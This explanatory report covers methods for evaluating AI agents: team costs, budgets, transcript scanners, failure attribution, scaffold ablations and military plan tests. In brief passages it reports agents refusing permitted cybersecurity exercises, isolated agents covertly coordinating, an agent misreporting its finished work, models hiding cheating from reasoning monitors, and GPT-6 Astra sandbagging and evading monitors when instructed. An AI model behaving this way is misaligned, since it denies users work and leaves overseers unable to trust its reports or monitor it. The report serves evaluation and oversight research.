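| Fails to coordinate | none | 0% | 1.8% | 3.2% | 12.4% |

The mixed team had the most ways to communicate and by far the most coordination failures, such as misread messages and two agents taking the same job. Teams in which an agent checked the others' work left out much less information, but the orchestrator's team still succeeded no more often than a single agent on average. Catching more errors of these kinds was evidently not enough to make up for the drawbacks of working as a team.

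Agents can also coordinate when nobody designed them to. In August 2026, METR published an investigation of about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation but had coordinated with one another. The investigators had to reconstruct what happened from the records. An evaluator who reads one agent's transcript at a time can miss such coordination, so the records should cover everything the agents share, and a test of supposedly independent agents should check that they were independent.

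### Are eight agents best?

In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) looked for the best team size. The title refers to Frederick Brooks's book on software projects, which observed that adding people can slow the work down. The researchers had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications, including an online shop and a library system. The best size was eight agents for five of the applications, six for a cinema booking system, and close to eight for the other two.

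However, the optimum refers to the average number of tokens per agent, which is the total divided by the number of agents. The total kept rising as the teams grew. These invented figures show how the two can diverge:

| Agents | Total tokens | Tokens per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| 8 | 40,000 | 5,000 |
| 16 | 112,000 | 7,000 |

The team of eight has the lowest average use per agent, but its total use is more than three times that of a single agent. The extra use is justified only if eight agents build a better application or finish much sooner. The study does not report quality or time by team size, and this result comes from one model, Kimi K2 Turbo, so it doesn't show that eight agents are the right number for a job.

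Kim and colleagues measured success with teams of different sizes. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, success was highest at seven agents and then fell. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, peaked with fewer agents when they worked as equals. The best team size seems to depend on the model as well as the task.

Wu and colleagues also designed a team of agents with specialised roles and a coordinator, and compared it with two existing systems on five applications. The team completed 84% of the required functions, while MetaGPT, an older multi-agent system, completed 51%. But the team used four times as many tokens as MetaGPT, so we can't tell whether its design or the extra tokens led to the better result. In the comparison with Claude Code, a coding agent, the team completed 85.7% of the functions and Claude Code completed 82.0%, with similar reported token use.

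That second comparison is closer to fair, though the gap is small for a test of only five tasks. Both systems also supposedly used 1,174 tokens on an inventory program, for which they produced 861 and 1,070 lines of working code. A line of code usually takes several tokens, so the true number must be much higher, and both systems' average token counts are too low.

### Dividing one budget

Teams of agents can run up costs that no single agent would. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a research system with four agents, two of which kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days. The system had no spending limit or stopping condition, and the bill came to $47,000.

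Their remedy is a contract that gives each agent a budget for every resource it may use, such as tokens, searches, time and money. The contract ends as soon as any one of these runs out. An agent that delegates work must pay for it from its own budget:

agent's own use + budgets it hands out ≤ agent's budget

Suppose an orchestrator has 100,000 tokens. It keeps 20,000 for planning and for combining the results, and gives its three subagents 40,000, 25,000 and 15,000. If the first subagent creates its own subagents, their tokens must come out of its 40,000. Because this rule applies at every level, the whole team can't use more than 100,000 tokens, however many agents it creates.

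Software has to enforce the rule. Ye and Tan cite research in which models often exceeded a tight budget that they knew only from their instructions. Checking the balance before each call to a model isn't enough, because two agents may check at the same moment. If 5,000 tokens remain and both agents then start a call that uses 4,000, the team exceeds its budget by 3,000. Yang and Shi avoided this by reserving tokens before each call and recording the actual use afterwards. Once the first agent had reserved 4,000 tokens, the second would see only 1,000 left.

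Their agents drew on one shared budget instead of fixed shares. A subagent with a fixed share may run out while another has plenty left over, but when the budget is shared, one wasteful agent can leave nothing for the rest. A compromise is to give each agent a small share and let the orchestrator top it up from a reserve.

Ye and Tan report that no agent in their delegation tests exceeded its share of the budget. This shows that enforcement worked, but not that the budget was divided well. To judge the division, evaluators should record how many subagents ran out before they finished, how much the others left unused, and whether the orchestrator kept enough to combine the results. If the 40,000-token subagent ran out while another left 12,000 of its 15,000 tokens unused, the orchestrator misjudged the work, even though the team stayed within its budget.

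### Did the team earn its cost?

The most important comparison is with a single agent on the same budget, but it is rare. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) reviewed 25 papers in this field and found no cost-adjusted comparisons across systems.

There is a theoretical reason to expect a close contest. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, assume that an agent's error shrinks as its budget grows, in proportion to the budget raised to the power −β. They also assume that agents built from the same model tend to make the same mistakes, with a correlation ρ. If n agents each get an equal share of the budget and the team averages their estimates, it follows that

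team's error / single agent's error = n^β × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

where the error is the average squared error. Take four agents and β = 0.5. With a quarter of the budget, each agent's error is twice as large as the single agent's. If their mistakes are unrelated, averaging cuts the error to a quarter, so the team's error is half the single agent's. If ρ is 0.5, averaging cuts it only to 0.625, and the team's error is 1.25 times the single agent's. The team comes out ahead only if ρ is below one third, and that is before it has paid for any messages. Four copies of one model can easily exceed that correlation, which is an argument for building teams from different models or giving the agents different information.

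An evaluator comparing a team with a single agent has to decide which tokens to match. In a trial by Yang and Shi, the single agent read 57 tokens for every one it wrote. Teams read even more because each agent needs the background, so Yang and Shi matched only the tokens the systems wrote. This holds the amount of reasoning equal, but a buyer also pays for the tokens the systems read.

The single agent also needs a sensible way to use the extra budget, because agents often stop early and raising the limit may change nothing. It could answer several times and submit the most common answer. Yang and Shi cite research in which teams designed by software cost up to ten times as much as combining five answers in this way, and mostly did worse. Another good control is one agent that plans, works and reviews in turn, following the same steps as the team.

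Some teams may pass this test. In *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a team determining value-added tax was 6.5 points more accurate than a single agent that used a similar number of tokens. But the study had only 40 cases, and the researchers reported the result as inconclusive, as they had committed in advance to do. In software development, Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models together did worse than one alone.

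Removing one agent shows whether that agent contributes anything. *ORCH*, in which several models analyse a multiple-choice question and one step merges their analyses, scored 73.3% with three models and 70.0% without the xAI model, so that model added 3.3 points. The merging seems to matter more, since a simple vote among the three models scored only 51.3%. For a fair test, the evaluator should divide the removed agent's token budget among the remaining agents. Otherwise a lower score could result from having fewer tokens rather than from losing the agent.

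The evaluator should also run the team without messages between agents, so that each agent sees only its own part of the task and a final step combines the results. If the score stays the same, the agents were working in parallel but not coordinating. If it drops, the messages were helping. The score can also rise, for example when one agent's mistake had been misleading the others through the messages.

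If messages are the weak point, the cause may lie with the sender or the receiver. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* separates the two by automating one side of the communication. In its tests, OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information they could have shared without hurting their own results. Small rewards for sharing helped these models, while clear rules for communication helped less skilled ones.

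Here is an invented example with all of these tests, for a team of four agents on 1,000 tasks:

| | Success | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, usual budget | 55% | $0.50 |
| One agent, team's budget | 61% | $2.00 |
| Full team | 68% | $2.00 |
| Team without messages | 63% | $2.00 |
| Team without its reviewer | 68% | $1.60 |

The team scores 13 points higher than the usual single agent, but 6 of those points come from the larger budget alone. Messages between the agents add 5 points. The reviewer costs $0.40 per task and adds nothing, so the developer should remove it and then rerun the single agent with $1.60 to match the team's new budget.

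## Which tools show what happens inside an agent's scaffold?

Removing the reviewer agent from a team can show that it added nothing, but not why. The reviewer may have found no errors, or it may have found some that the other agents ignored. To find out, an evaluator has to look at the transcripts. One transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, so evaluators increasingly search them with software. This works only if the scaffold recorded the information they need.

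### What the scaffold has to record

| What to record | What an evaluator can check with it |
|---|---|
| Every prompt, with the list of tools and the settings | Whether the agent knew its budget and had a better tool available |
| Every plan and every revision | Whether the agent followed its plan, and what came before a change |
| Every tool call and result, with its cost and its start and end times | Where the money and time went |
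| Messages between agents, with sender and receiver | Which agent knew what, and when |
| Anything removed from the model's memory, and any summary that replaced it | Whether the agent could still see a fact that it ignored |
| The final state of files, accounts and databases | Whether the agent's account of its work is true |

OpenTelemetry, a standard for logging what software does, is a common format for such records. It divides a run into spans, each covering one operation, such as a call to a model or a tool. A span can contain other spans. If the span for an orchestrator's order to a subagent contains the spans for everything the subagent then did, the evaluator can add up the cost of each subtask.

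Evaluators can easily overlook changes to the model's memory. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long run the scaffold drops old messages or replaces them with a summary (called compaction). An evaluator who reads the full history may then blame the agent for ignoring a notice that the scaffold had already removed. The record should therefore show exactly what the model received at each call.

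The final state matters because the transcript alone can hide a failure. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to track a user's February spending and update a report. The agent replied that it had updated the report, but the total for Amazon was $1,147 in the saved report and $1,832.48 in the account data the agent had retrieved during the run. An evaluator needs both the report and the account data to notice the mismatch.

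The grading system SAURON checks each claim against the transcript or the final state before relying on it. In a test with deliberately planted faults, it caught 97% of them and raised false alarms on 2% of clean runs. For faults in which an agent's attempt to save something silently failed, two other graders that received the full transcript flagged the clean versions of the runs more often than the faulty ones. The same team built SAURON and the test, and all the runs came from one model doing personal-assistant work, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

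### Turning transcripts into data

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that the UK AI Security Institute developed with other evaluators. The evaluator decides what the analysis is for, organises the logs, reads some of them, narrows the question, writes a scanner, checks its output against human labels and uses the results. A scanner is any automatic way of detecting a pattern, from a keyword search to a language model that answers a question about each transcript.

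Their worked example starts with an unexpectedly low score on 40 cybersecurity exercises, which agents attempted ten times each. The researchers put the logs into a database and removed empty and incomplete runs. This step is risky when evaluating resource management, because it could remove runs that stopped when their budget ran out, which may be among the most informative.

Researchers who read some low-scoring runs found that agents had declined key steps, often describing them as "too dangerous". They first searched for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", but this missed refusals phrased in other ways. So they had a language model sort each transcript into one of four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. In early trials, the model sometimes carried on with the cybersecurity exercise instead of grading it, so the researchers had to make its instructions clearer.

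They also recommend making the scanner cite the messages it relies on, because scanners sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript. An "other" category lets the scanner flag cases that nobody expected.

On 400 labelled samples, the refusal scanner scored 0.998 out of 1 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. This score needs some caution because the paper names GPT-5 as the scanner's model but credits the score to Claude Sonnet 4, and because one researcher provided the labels. After reviewing the scanner's mistakes, the researchers also widened one category to include agents that abandon a task as unsolvable, then retested the scanner on the same labelled set. A scanner will usually score better on examples that were used to improve it, so the final check should use new ones.

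Refusals are also fairly easy to recognise. Dubois and colleagues list signs of poor planning that a scanner could look for, such as actions that don't match the plan or repeated failures without a change of strategy. These signs take more judgement to recognise, so a scanner for them will probably score lower.

### What Inspect Scout and Docent let an evaluator ask

Inspect Scout is an open-source tool for asking the same question about thousands of transcripts. The evaluator writes the question and chooses whether the answer should be yes or no, a number, a category or another form. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, the tool's documentation, gives the example of checking whether a faulty test environment prevented the agent from finishing. Scout can also search for fixed phrases, which costs less than using a model, and compare its answers with human labels. It reads transcripts from several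 other logging tools and can handle runs with many agents or with compaction.

The UK AI Security Institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* lists some ready-made scanners for refusals, signs that a model knows it is being tested, and attempts to call unavailable tools. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) contributed to the seven-step method. Its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* reports that CAISI used similar tools to find and fix cheating in its own tests.

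Docent, which Transluce released in 2025, is more useful when the evaluator doesn't yet know what to ask. It searches transcripts for broken tasks, faults in the scaffold and unexpected behaviour. On InterCode, a set of computing tasks, it showed that agents kept trying to use software packages that weren't installed. Adding the packages raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6% to 78%. Without the transcripts, an evaluator might have blamed those failures on bad planning.

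### A scanner for wasted spending

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether agents keep spending after their plan has failed. The scanner needs a definition of failure that two people would apply in the same way. For example, a plan has failed when a tool result shows that a step on which the rest depends can't work. A single timeout doesn't count, because trying again may help. The scanner then puts each run into one of five categories:

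| Category | Definition |
|---|---|
| No failure | No result contradicted the plan |
| Revised | The agent changed its plan within three actions of the failure |
| Stopped | The agent gave up or asked for help within three actions |
| Kept spending | The agent took more than three further actions before it revised its plan or stopped |
| Other | None of these fits |

The scanner should read the transcript without the final score, to limit hindsight bias. It has to cite the message that showed the failure and, if the agent changed course, the message where it did. Ordinary software can then add up the cost of everything in between, since models are unreliable at counting over long texts. If a supplier's website requires a password at message 12 and the agent tries 17 more addresses on the same site, the result might be "kept spending, $1.40".

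To check the scanner, people label a sample of transcripts without seeing its answers. The two main measures are

precision = correct flags / all flags

recall = correct flags / all real cases

Real cases may be rare, so checking a random sample would mostly turn up runs without the problem. It is more efficient to sample the flagged and unflagged transcripts separately. Here are invented results for 1,000 transcripts:

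| | Transcripts | Checked by people | Real cases found | Estimated real cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged "kept spending" | 100 | 50 | 40 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 900 | 90 | 3 | 30 |

Precision is 40/50, or 80%. It would be a mistake to calculate recall as 40/43, or 93%, because people checked half of the flagged transcripts but only a tenth of the others. Each missed case in the sample stands for ten in the full set. The correct estimate is 80 / (80 + 30), or 73%. F1 is then

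2 × 0.80 × 0.73 / (0.80 + 0.73) = 0.76

The estimate of recall is still rough. Finding 3 missed cases in a sample of 90 is consistent with about 6 to 85 missed cases among all 900 unflagged transcripts, so recall could be as low as 49% or as high as 93%. Checking more of these transcripts would narrow the range. Overall accuracy would be a poor substitute for these measures because a scanner that never flagged anything would be right 89% of the time.

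The evaluator should also check the scanner's detection rate for each agent separately. Suppose an agent that writes out its plans and one that doesn't both waste money in 20% of runs. If the scanner catches 90% of those runs for the first agent and 50% for the second, it will flag 18% of the first agent's runs and 10% of the second's, even with no false alarms, and the agent that explains less will look more careful.

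### What 6,390 transcripts contained

The UK AI Security Institute reviewed a large set of its own tests to check whether the pass rates were reliable and what the agents had done. Nine models from two developers attempted 71 cybersecurity exercises ten times each, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The researchers read a sample of failed runs, measured the length and make-up of all the transcripts, then searched for particular behaviours. They called the developers A and B and numbered each one's models from oldest to newest.

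The transcript lengths revealed the most serious fault. About 30% of model B4's transcripts were around 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 typically submitted this text as an answer, and it called the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. It used up its budget on refusals, so its pass rate was not a fair measure of its skill.

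Other models gave up more gradually. A1, B2 and B3 worked on an exercise for a while, then called it impossible or asked the user for help, although no user was there. As their messages grew longer, they called fewer tools. B1, B2 and B3 made a tool call in fewer than 75% of their messages, so the scaffold kept prompting them to continue, which used up tokens. A4 went back and forth between approaches, and B1 repeated the same calls.

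The researchers set reasoning to "high" for all the reasoning models, but A3 and A4 hardly used it. An evaluator who looked only at the settings would have assumed that these two had reasoned at length.

The review shows that transcripts can reveal serious faults in a test, but it doesn't show how much the faults changed the scores, because the researchers did not rerun the exercises with the faults fixed. They also used the model-based scanner on only some of the runs and checked its results informally. Scanning 90 long transcripts cost about £30 per question. At that rate, scanning all 6,390 would have cost about £2,100 per question, or less if the others were shorter.

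### Finding the step that caused a failure

A scanner can detect that a run went wrong without showing where. Two test sets measure how well models locate the error. Who&When contains 184 failed runs from two multi-agent systems, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026). Each run has a human label for the decisive error, the earliest mistake that caused the failure. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested current models on two groups of these runs, which average 9 and 29 steps.

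| | Right agent, short runs | Right step, short runs | Right agent, long runs | Right step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

A random guess would find the right step about 11% of the time in a nine-step run and 3% of the time in a 29-step run, so these models do much better than chance. But they miss it in about half of the short runs and most of the long ones. The percentages imply only 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 on the long runs is a single run.

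Zheng and colleagues argue that models contain more information about the error than they express in their answers. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of small models. With Qwen 7B, it found the step with the error in 48% of the short runs, compared with 14% for the best prompt. Unlike the prompted model, though, the classifier had learned from labelled runs, so some of the gain could come from learning where errors usually occur.

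*OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), a collection of runs by AI research agents, has 116 runs with errors, and in 68.1% of them the first error is at the first tool call. A program that always picked the first tool call would therefore be right 68.1% of the time without reading the runs. Evaluators should compare any method for locating errors with the best fixed guess.

The second test set, TRAIL, has 148 transcripts with 841 marked errors. Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, include several types that concern planning and resources: needlessly repeated tool calls, drifting from the goal, and poor coordination of subtasks. In 2025, the best model found both the place and the type of an error 11% of the time. Sanayei and colleagues ran the test again in 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol:

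| | Research runs, right place | Research runs, right place and type | Software runs, right place | Software runs, right place and type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAIL's original judge | 55% | 22% | 21% | 4% |
| SAURON | 73% | 44% | 43% | 10% |

The same model located far more errors when it could search the transcript in pieces and had to verify its claims. This cost about $5.70 per transcript, twice as much as the original judge. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) points out that the software runs are harder, probably because they are longer and contain more tool calls. The percentages show the share of marked errors that the judge found, so they don't measure false alarms.

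An approximate location may be enough for a person who then reads the surrounding messages. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), another method, came within five steps of the labelled error in 72.8% of cases. Software that must intervene before the error causes damage needs a location at or just before the error, and only 50.2% of the predictions were at the error or up to three steps before it. These rates are hard to interpret without knowing the length of the runs, since a window of five steps on either side would cover most of a nine-step run.

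To test whether a suspected step caused the failure, the evaluator can restore the agent to its state just before that step, correct the step and let the agent continue. It should do this several times, and also rerun the agent several times from the same point without the correction. If 8 of 10 corrected runs and 7 of 10 uncorrected runs succeed, the original failure was mostly bad luck.

### Swapping one part at a time

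An evaluator can find out how much of a result comes from the model and how much from the scaffold, the software around it, by changing one part of the scaffold and keeping the model, tasks and budget the same.

- **Planner:** give the agent a plan that experts have checked, or one by another model.
- **Memory:** compare the full history with a shortened one or a summary.
- **Tools:** add or repair a tool, as in the InterCode test.
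- **Control loop:** change how the software hands out steps, or when it tells the agent to continue or stop. Matching the software to the type of plan raised success substantially in some of the household tests.

Parts can depend on each other, so one round of swaps isn't enough. Take an invented agent with an old and a new version of two parts:

| Success rate | Old memory | New memory |
|---|---|---|
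| Old planner | 40% | 52% |
| New planner | 44% | 70% |

In the old scaffold, the new planner alone adds 4 points and the new memory alone adds 12. Together they add 30, which is 14 more than the sum of their separate gains. Perhaps the new planner writes long plans, which help only if the agent can remember them. An evaluator who tested the planner only with the old memory would probably have discarded it.

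OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a test that changed only how the scaffold handled memory. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the agent must work out by playing. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out each game again at every move, using only its past moves and brief notes.

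OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its models are better than their scores. It also doesn't give separate scores for the two changes, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, ran a similar comparison, this time on semi-private games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the results on two scaffolds. The standard scaffold is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other uses OpenAI's own memory management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compacts long histories.

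| Reasoning effort | Score, standard scaffold | Score, OpenAI's memory management | Cost, standard scaffold | Cost, OpenAI's memory management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | about $26,000 | about $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | about $37,000 | about $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | about $41,000 | about $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | about $48,000 | about $19,000 |
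| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | about $38,000 | about $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | about $50,000 | about $23,000 |

The two best-known scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, differ in reasoning effort as well as scaffold. At maximum effort, changing the scaffold raised the score from 62.7% to 98.6%, or 36 points. At low effort, it added 80 points. Reasoning effort made a large difference on the standard scaffold and almost none on the other. We therefore cannot attribute a fixed number of points to the model and another to the scaffold.

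The last row makes it doubtful that preserving the model's reasoning explains the whole difference. If "none" means the model did no separate reasoning, there was little to preserve, yet the score rose by 61 points. Compaction or some other difference between the scaffolds may matter more. Running the test with one feature switched on at a time would show how much each contributes.

Mixing scores from different scaffolds can badly distort a comparison between models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard scaffold. Astra scored 62.7% on that scaffold, which is still far above Sol's score.

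ARC Prize now publishes scores both with the standard scaffold and with OpenAI's memory management. The standard scaffold is better for comparing models under the same conditions, and it also tests whether a model can decide for itself what to remember. The score with OpenAI's memory management is more useful to someone who will use Astra with that feature.

### The limits of written reasoning

Evaluators also have less to read when an agent uses OpenAI's memory management, because ARC Prize can't see the reasoning it preserves. On the standard scaffold, Astra's notes are visible. In one game, Astra noted in shorthand which mechanisms to extend or shorten, and in what order. An evaluator can compare such a note with the actions that followed.

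Visible reasoning can also mislead, because a model can choose an answer first and justify it afterward, or leave out the reason that decided its answer. Sanayei and colleagues cite research in which models trained against a monitor of their reasoning learned to hide evidence of cheating.

This problem may be growing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without detection, and it sometimes got past the company's monitors during sabotage tasks.

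These results show what Astra can do when instructed, and they aren't evidence that it hides its reasoning in ordinary work. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules, and saw no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. Still, an agent that underperformed on purpose could look just like one that planned badly, and its written reasoning might not reveal the difference. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's reasoning.

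An evaluator can treat an agent's plan or note as part of the scaffold and change it to see whether the agent uses it. If a note lists three steps, the evaluator can reverse two of them before the agent's next action. An agent that follows the changed order is using the note. If it keeps to the original order, it may have ignored the note or noticed that the change made no sense, so the test works best when both orders are reasonable.

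### What actions alone can show

An agent's actions show what information it obtained before deciding, how often it repeated a failed step, what resources it used and whether it checked its work. They can also rule out luck. If an agent has four possible moves at each turn and only one sequence of ten moves solves a puzzle, ten random moves would solve it about once in a million tries (1/4^10).

ARC Prize relies on this kind of evidence. With OpenAI's memory management and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This is strong evidence that it worked out the rules quickly, whatever its hidden reasoning contained. But the action count leaves out the computation between actions, so it doesn't show whether Astra planned efficiently or searched through a huge number of possibilities.

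It is harder to show from actions that an agent looked ahead, because good moves can also come from choosing whatever seems best at each moment. The evaluator needs tasks in which looking ahead changes the first move. Imagine an agent that has to deliver parcels to a customer nearby and another across town. In half of the tasks the distant customer closes at noon, and in the other half both are open all day. Here are invented results for 20 tasks of each kind:

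| | Goes to the distant customer first |
|---|---|
| Distant customer closes at noon | 18 of 20 |
| Both customers open all day | 3 of 20 |

The closing time clearly affected the agent's choice, but the agent may just have followed the rule "earliest deadline first", which requires no plan. To test this, the evaluator can add tasks in which the rule fails, for instance because the customer with the earliest deadline is so far away that visiting them first would make the agent miss two others. An agent that skips that customer and reaches the other two must be using more than the rule.

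## How do armed forces judge a plan, and how did AI-made plans fare?

Military officers have to judge a plan before anyone carries it out, and their manuals set out tests for this. A commander's staff usually prepares several plans, called courses of action. The staff checks each one, plays out the better ones against an imagined opponent, and recommends one to the commander, who decides.

### Five tests of a course of action

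Joint Publication 5-0 is the US manual for planning operations that involve more than one service. Under its 2020 edition, a course of action must be adequate, feasible, acceptable, distinguishable and complete. US Army manuals say "suitable" instead of "adequate". Air Command and Staff College's *Joint Campaigning JC5520 Syllabus* (2026) cites a newer edition of Joint Publication 5-0, from July 2025. The current edition of *AJP-5*, NATO's planning manual, has very similar tests.

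For example, a town library might have to move 12,000 books to a new building over a weekend and reopen on Monday morning. Staff will pack the books into 400 crates on Friday. One van will carry 50 crates per trip, each round trip takes two hours, and the driver works eight hours a day. Volunteers will shelve the books as they arrive.

| Test | Question | The library's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Would it achieve the aim if it worked? | Yes. Leaving the books in crates would not be enough |
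| Feasible | Do time, space and resources allow it? | Only just: 8 trips take 16 hours, and the driver has 16 |
| Acceptable | Is the result worth the cost and risk? | Yes, if the town would rather pay for a van than close the library for a week |
| Distinguishable | Does it differ in substance from the other options? | Yes, if the other option is to move one department a week. No, if it is the same move with another hire firm |
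| Complete | Does it cover who does what, when, where and how? | No. Nobody has the job of fetching the keys to the new building |

NATO's manual tells the staff to fix or reject any course of action that fails even one test, and not to show it to the commander until it passes. This is stricter than averaging several scores, as *ASTRA* does. The library's plan passes four of the five tests, but the building would still be locked when the volunteers arrived.

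The tests require different kinds of knowledge. The library can settle feasibility with arithmetic, but acceptability depends on what the town values. Distinguishability compares options, so it does not apply when there is only one. NATO allows a commander to tell the staff to develop a single course of action in an emergency.

A plan that passes all five tests may still fail, or be worse than another available plan. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electronic Library* describes doctrine as official advice and puts the commander's judgement above it in all situations.

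### Was the task done, and did it help?

Once an operation is under way, the staff uses measures of performance to check whether the force did its tasks, and measures of effectiveness to check whether the situation is getting closer to the aim. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 5-0 Executive Summary*, this assessment is meant to correct and refine both the plan and its execution.

In the library's move, the number of crates delivered is a measure of performance, and the share of readers who find the book they want is a measure of effectiveness. Suppose all 400 crates arrive on time, but only 70% of readers find their book in the first week, compared with 95% in the old building. The movers did everything in the plan, but the library works less well than before, perhaps because nobody checked the order of the shelves. The librarians need the earlier figure of 95% to tell whether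 70% is a problem.

Using both measures helps the evaluator locate a fault. If the tasks are done but the aim is no closer, the plan probably rested on a wrong assumption. If the tasks are not done, the evaluator should look first at execution and feasibility. An agent can also reach its aim with most of its tasks undone, as happened in the hierarchical runs on SWE-bench Verified. This suggests that those tasks were unnecessary.

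An agent's own report often gives only the first kind of measure. If its job is to reduce unpaid invoices, it may report that it sent 500 reminders. To measure effectiveness, the evaluator would compare payments from those customers with payments from similar customers who got no reminder, because some would have paid anyway.

### Wargames before, reviews afterwards

In a wargame, some staff play their own side and others play the opponent. The two sides take turns acting and responding, and an umpire or a set of rules decides what happens. NATO's planners prepare for wargames by working out the opponent's most likely and most dangerous courses of action before they develop their own.

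In a wargame of the library's plan, someone can play the traffic and the weather, since there is no enemy. If the van breaks down for two hours on Saturday, the driver can make only seven trips, and 1,500 books will be missing on Monday. The plan passed the feasibility test because that test assumed everything would go as expected. The wargame shows that the plan has no slack while there is still time to hire the van for Friday evening as well.

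An evaluator can do the same with an agent's plan by having a second model read it and choose the disturbance that would disrupt it most. This can reveal a weakness but not how likely it is to matter, and if the second model is a poor umpire, it can report weaknesses that don't exist or miss real ones.

The after-action review takes place when the work is over. In the US Army's version, the people who took part discuss what they meant to happen, what happened, why the two differed, and what to do differently next time. They review successes too. If the library finished its move on time only because the roads were empty, it should not plan the next one the same way.

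An evaluator can answer the first two questions about an agent from its plan and transcript. Rerunning the agent from the suspected step gives better evidence on the third question than the agent's own explanation does.

### DASH-2: ten plans in eight seconds

In 2025 the US Air Force compared people and software in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). For the second experiment, DASH-2, six companies and one Air Force team had two weeks to build software that recommends a weapon system for a given target.

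Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, gave reporters the best-known figures. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), staff made three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while software made ten in about eight seconds, or 400 times as many per minute. But Claude added that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". His example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud. In doctrinal terms, that plan failed on feasibility. Breaking Defense points out that such errors take more expertise to correct than absurd ones.

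The official press release, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, was more positive and called the software's accuracy "on par with human performance". The two accounts are compatible if the staff's plans were wrong just as often, but the release gives no error rate for the staff. It says that 70% of one tool's recommendations were valid and that a single change to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%. The second figure is only an estimate until someone tests the corrected tool on new problems.

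The reported numbers of plans are also hard to reconcile. Two companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and Henley writes that machines generated 30 times as many options as people. But at the rate Claude described, one group of staff would produce about 11 options in an hour, so each tool produced more than 500 times as many. Perhaps the release combines the options from several groups of staff, or counts options differently.

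Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 for each problem. If most of them differ only in small details, they fail the test of distinguishability, and the commander has far fewer than 300 real choices. The release doesn't say how many differed in substance.

The eight seconds also leave out the time a person needs to check the plans, and Claude expected such checks to remain necessary for the foreseeable future. If an officer needs two minutes for each plan, checking all ten takes 20 minutes, which is longer than the staff took to write three. Checking only three takes six minutes. The software could still save a good deal of time, but the speedup would be far smaller than 400-fold.

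### DASH-3: 97% against 48%

The third experiment took place in Las Vegas in September 2025, with military personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain. The problems were broader. Some were routine, such as redirecting aircraft whose base had been damaged, and others were unusual, such as protecting a disabled navy vessel that was drifting. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports the results:

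| | People | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce courses of action | about 19 minutes | under one minute |
| Share that was viable and tactically valid | 48% | 97% for the best tool |

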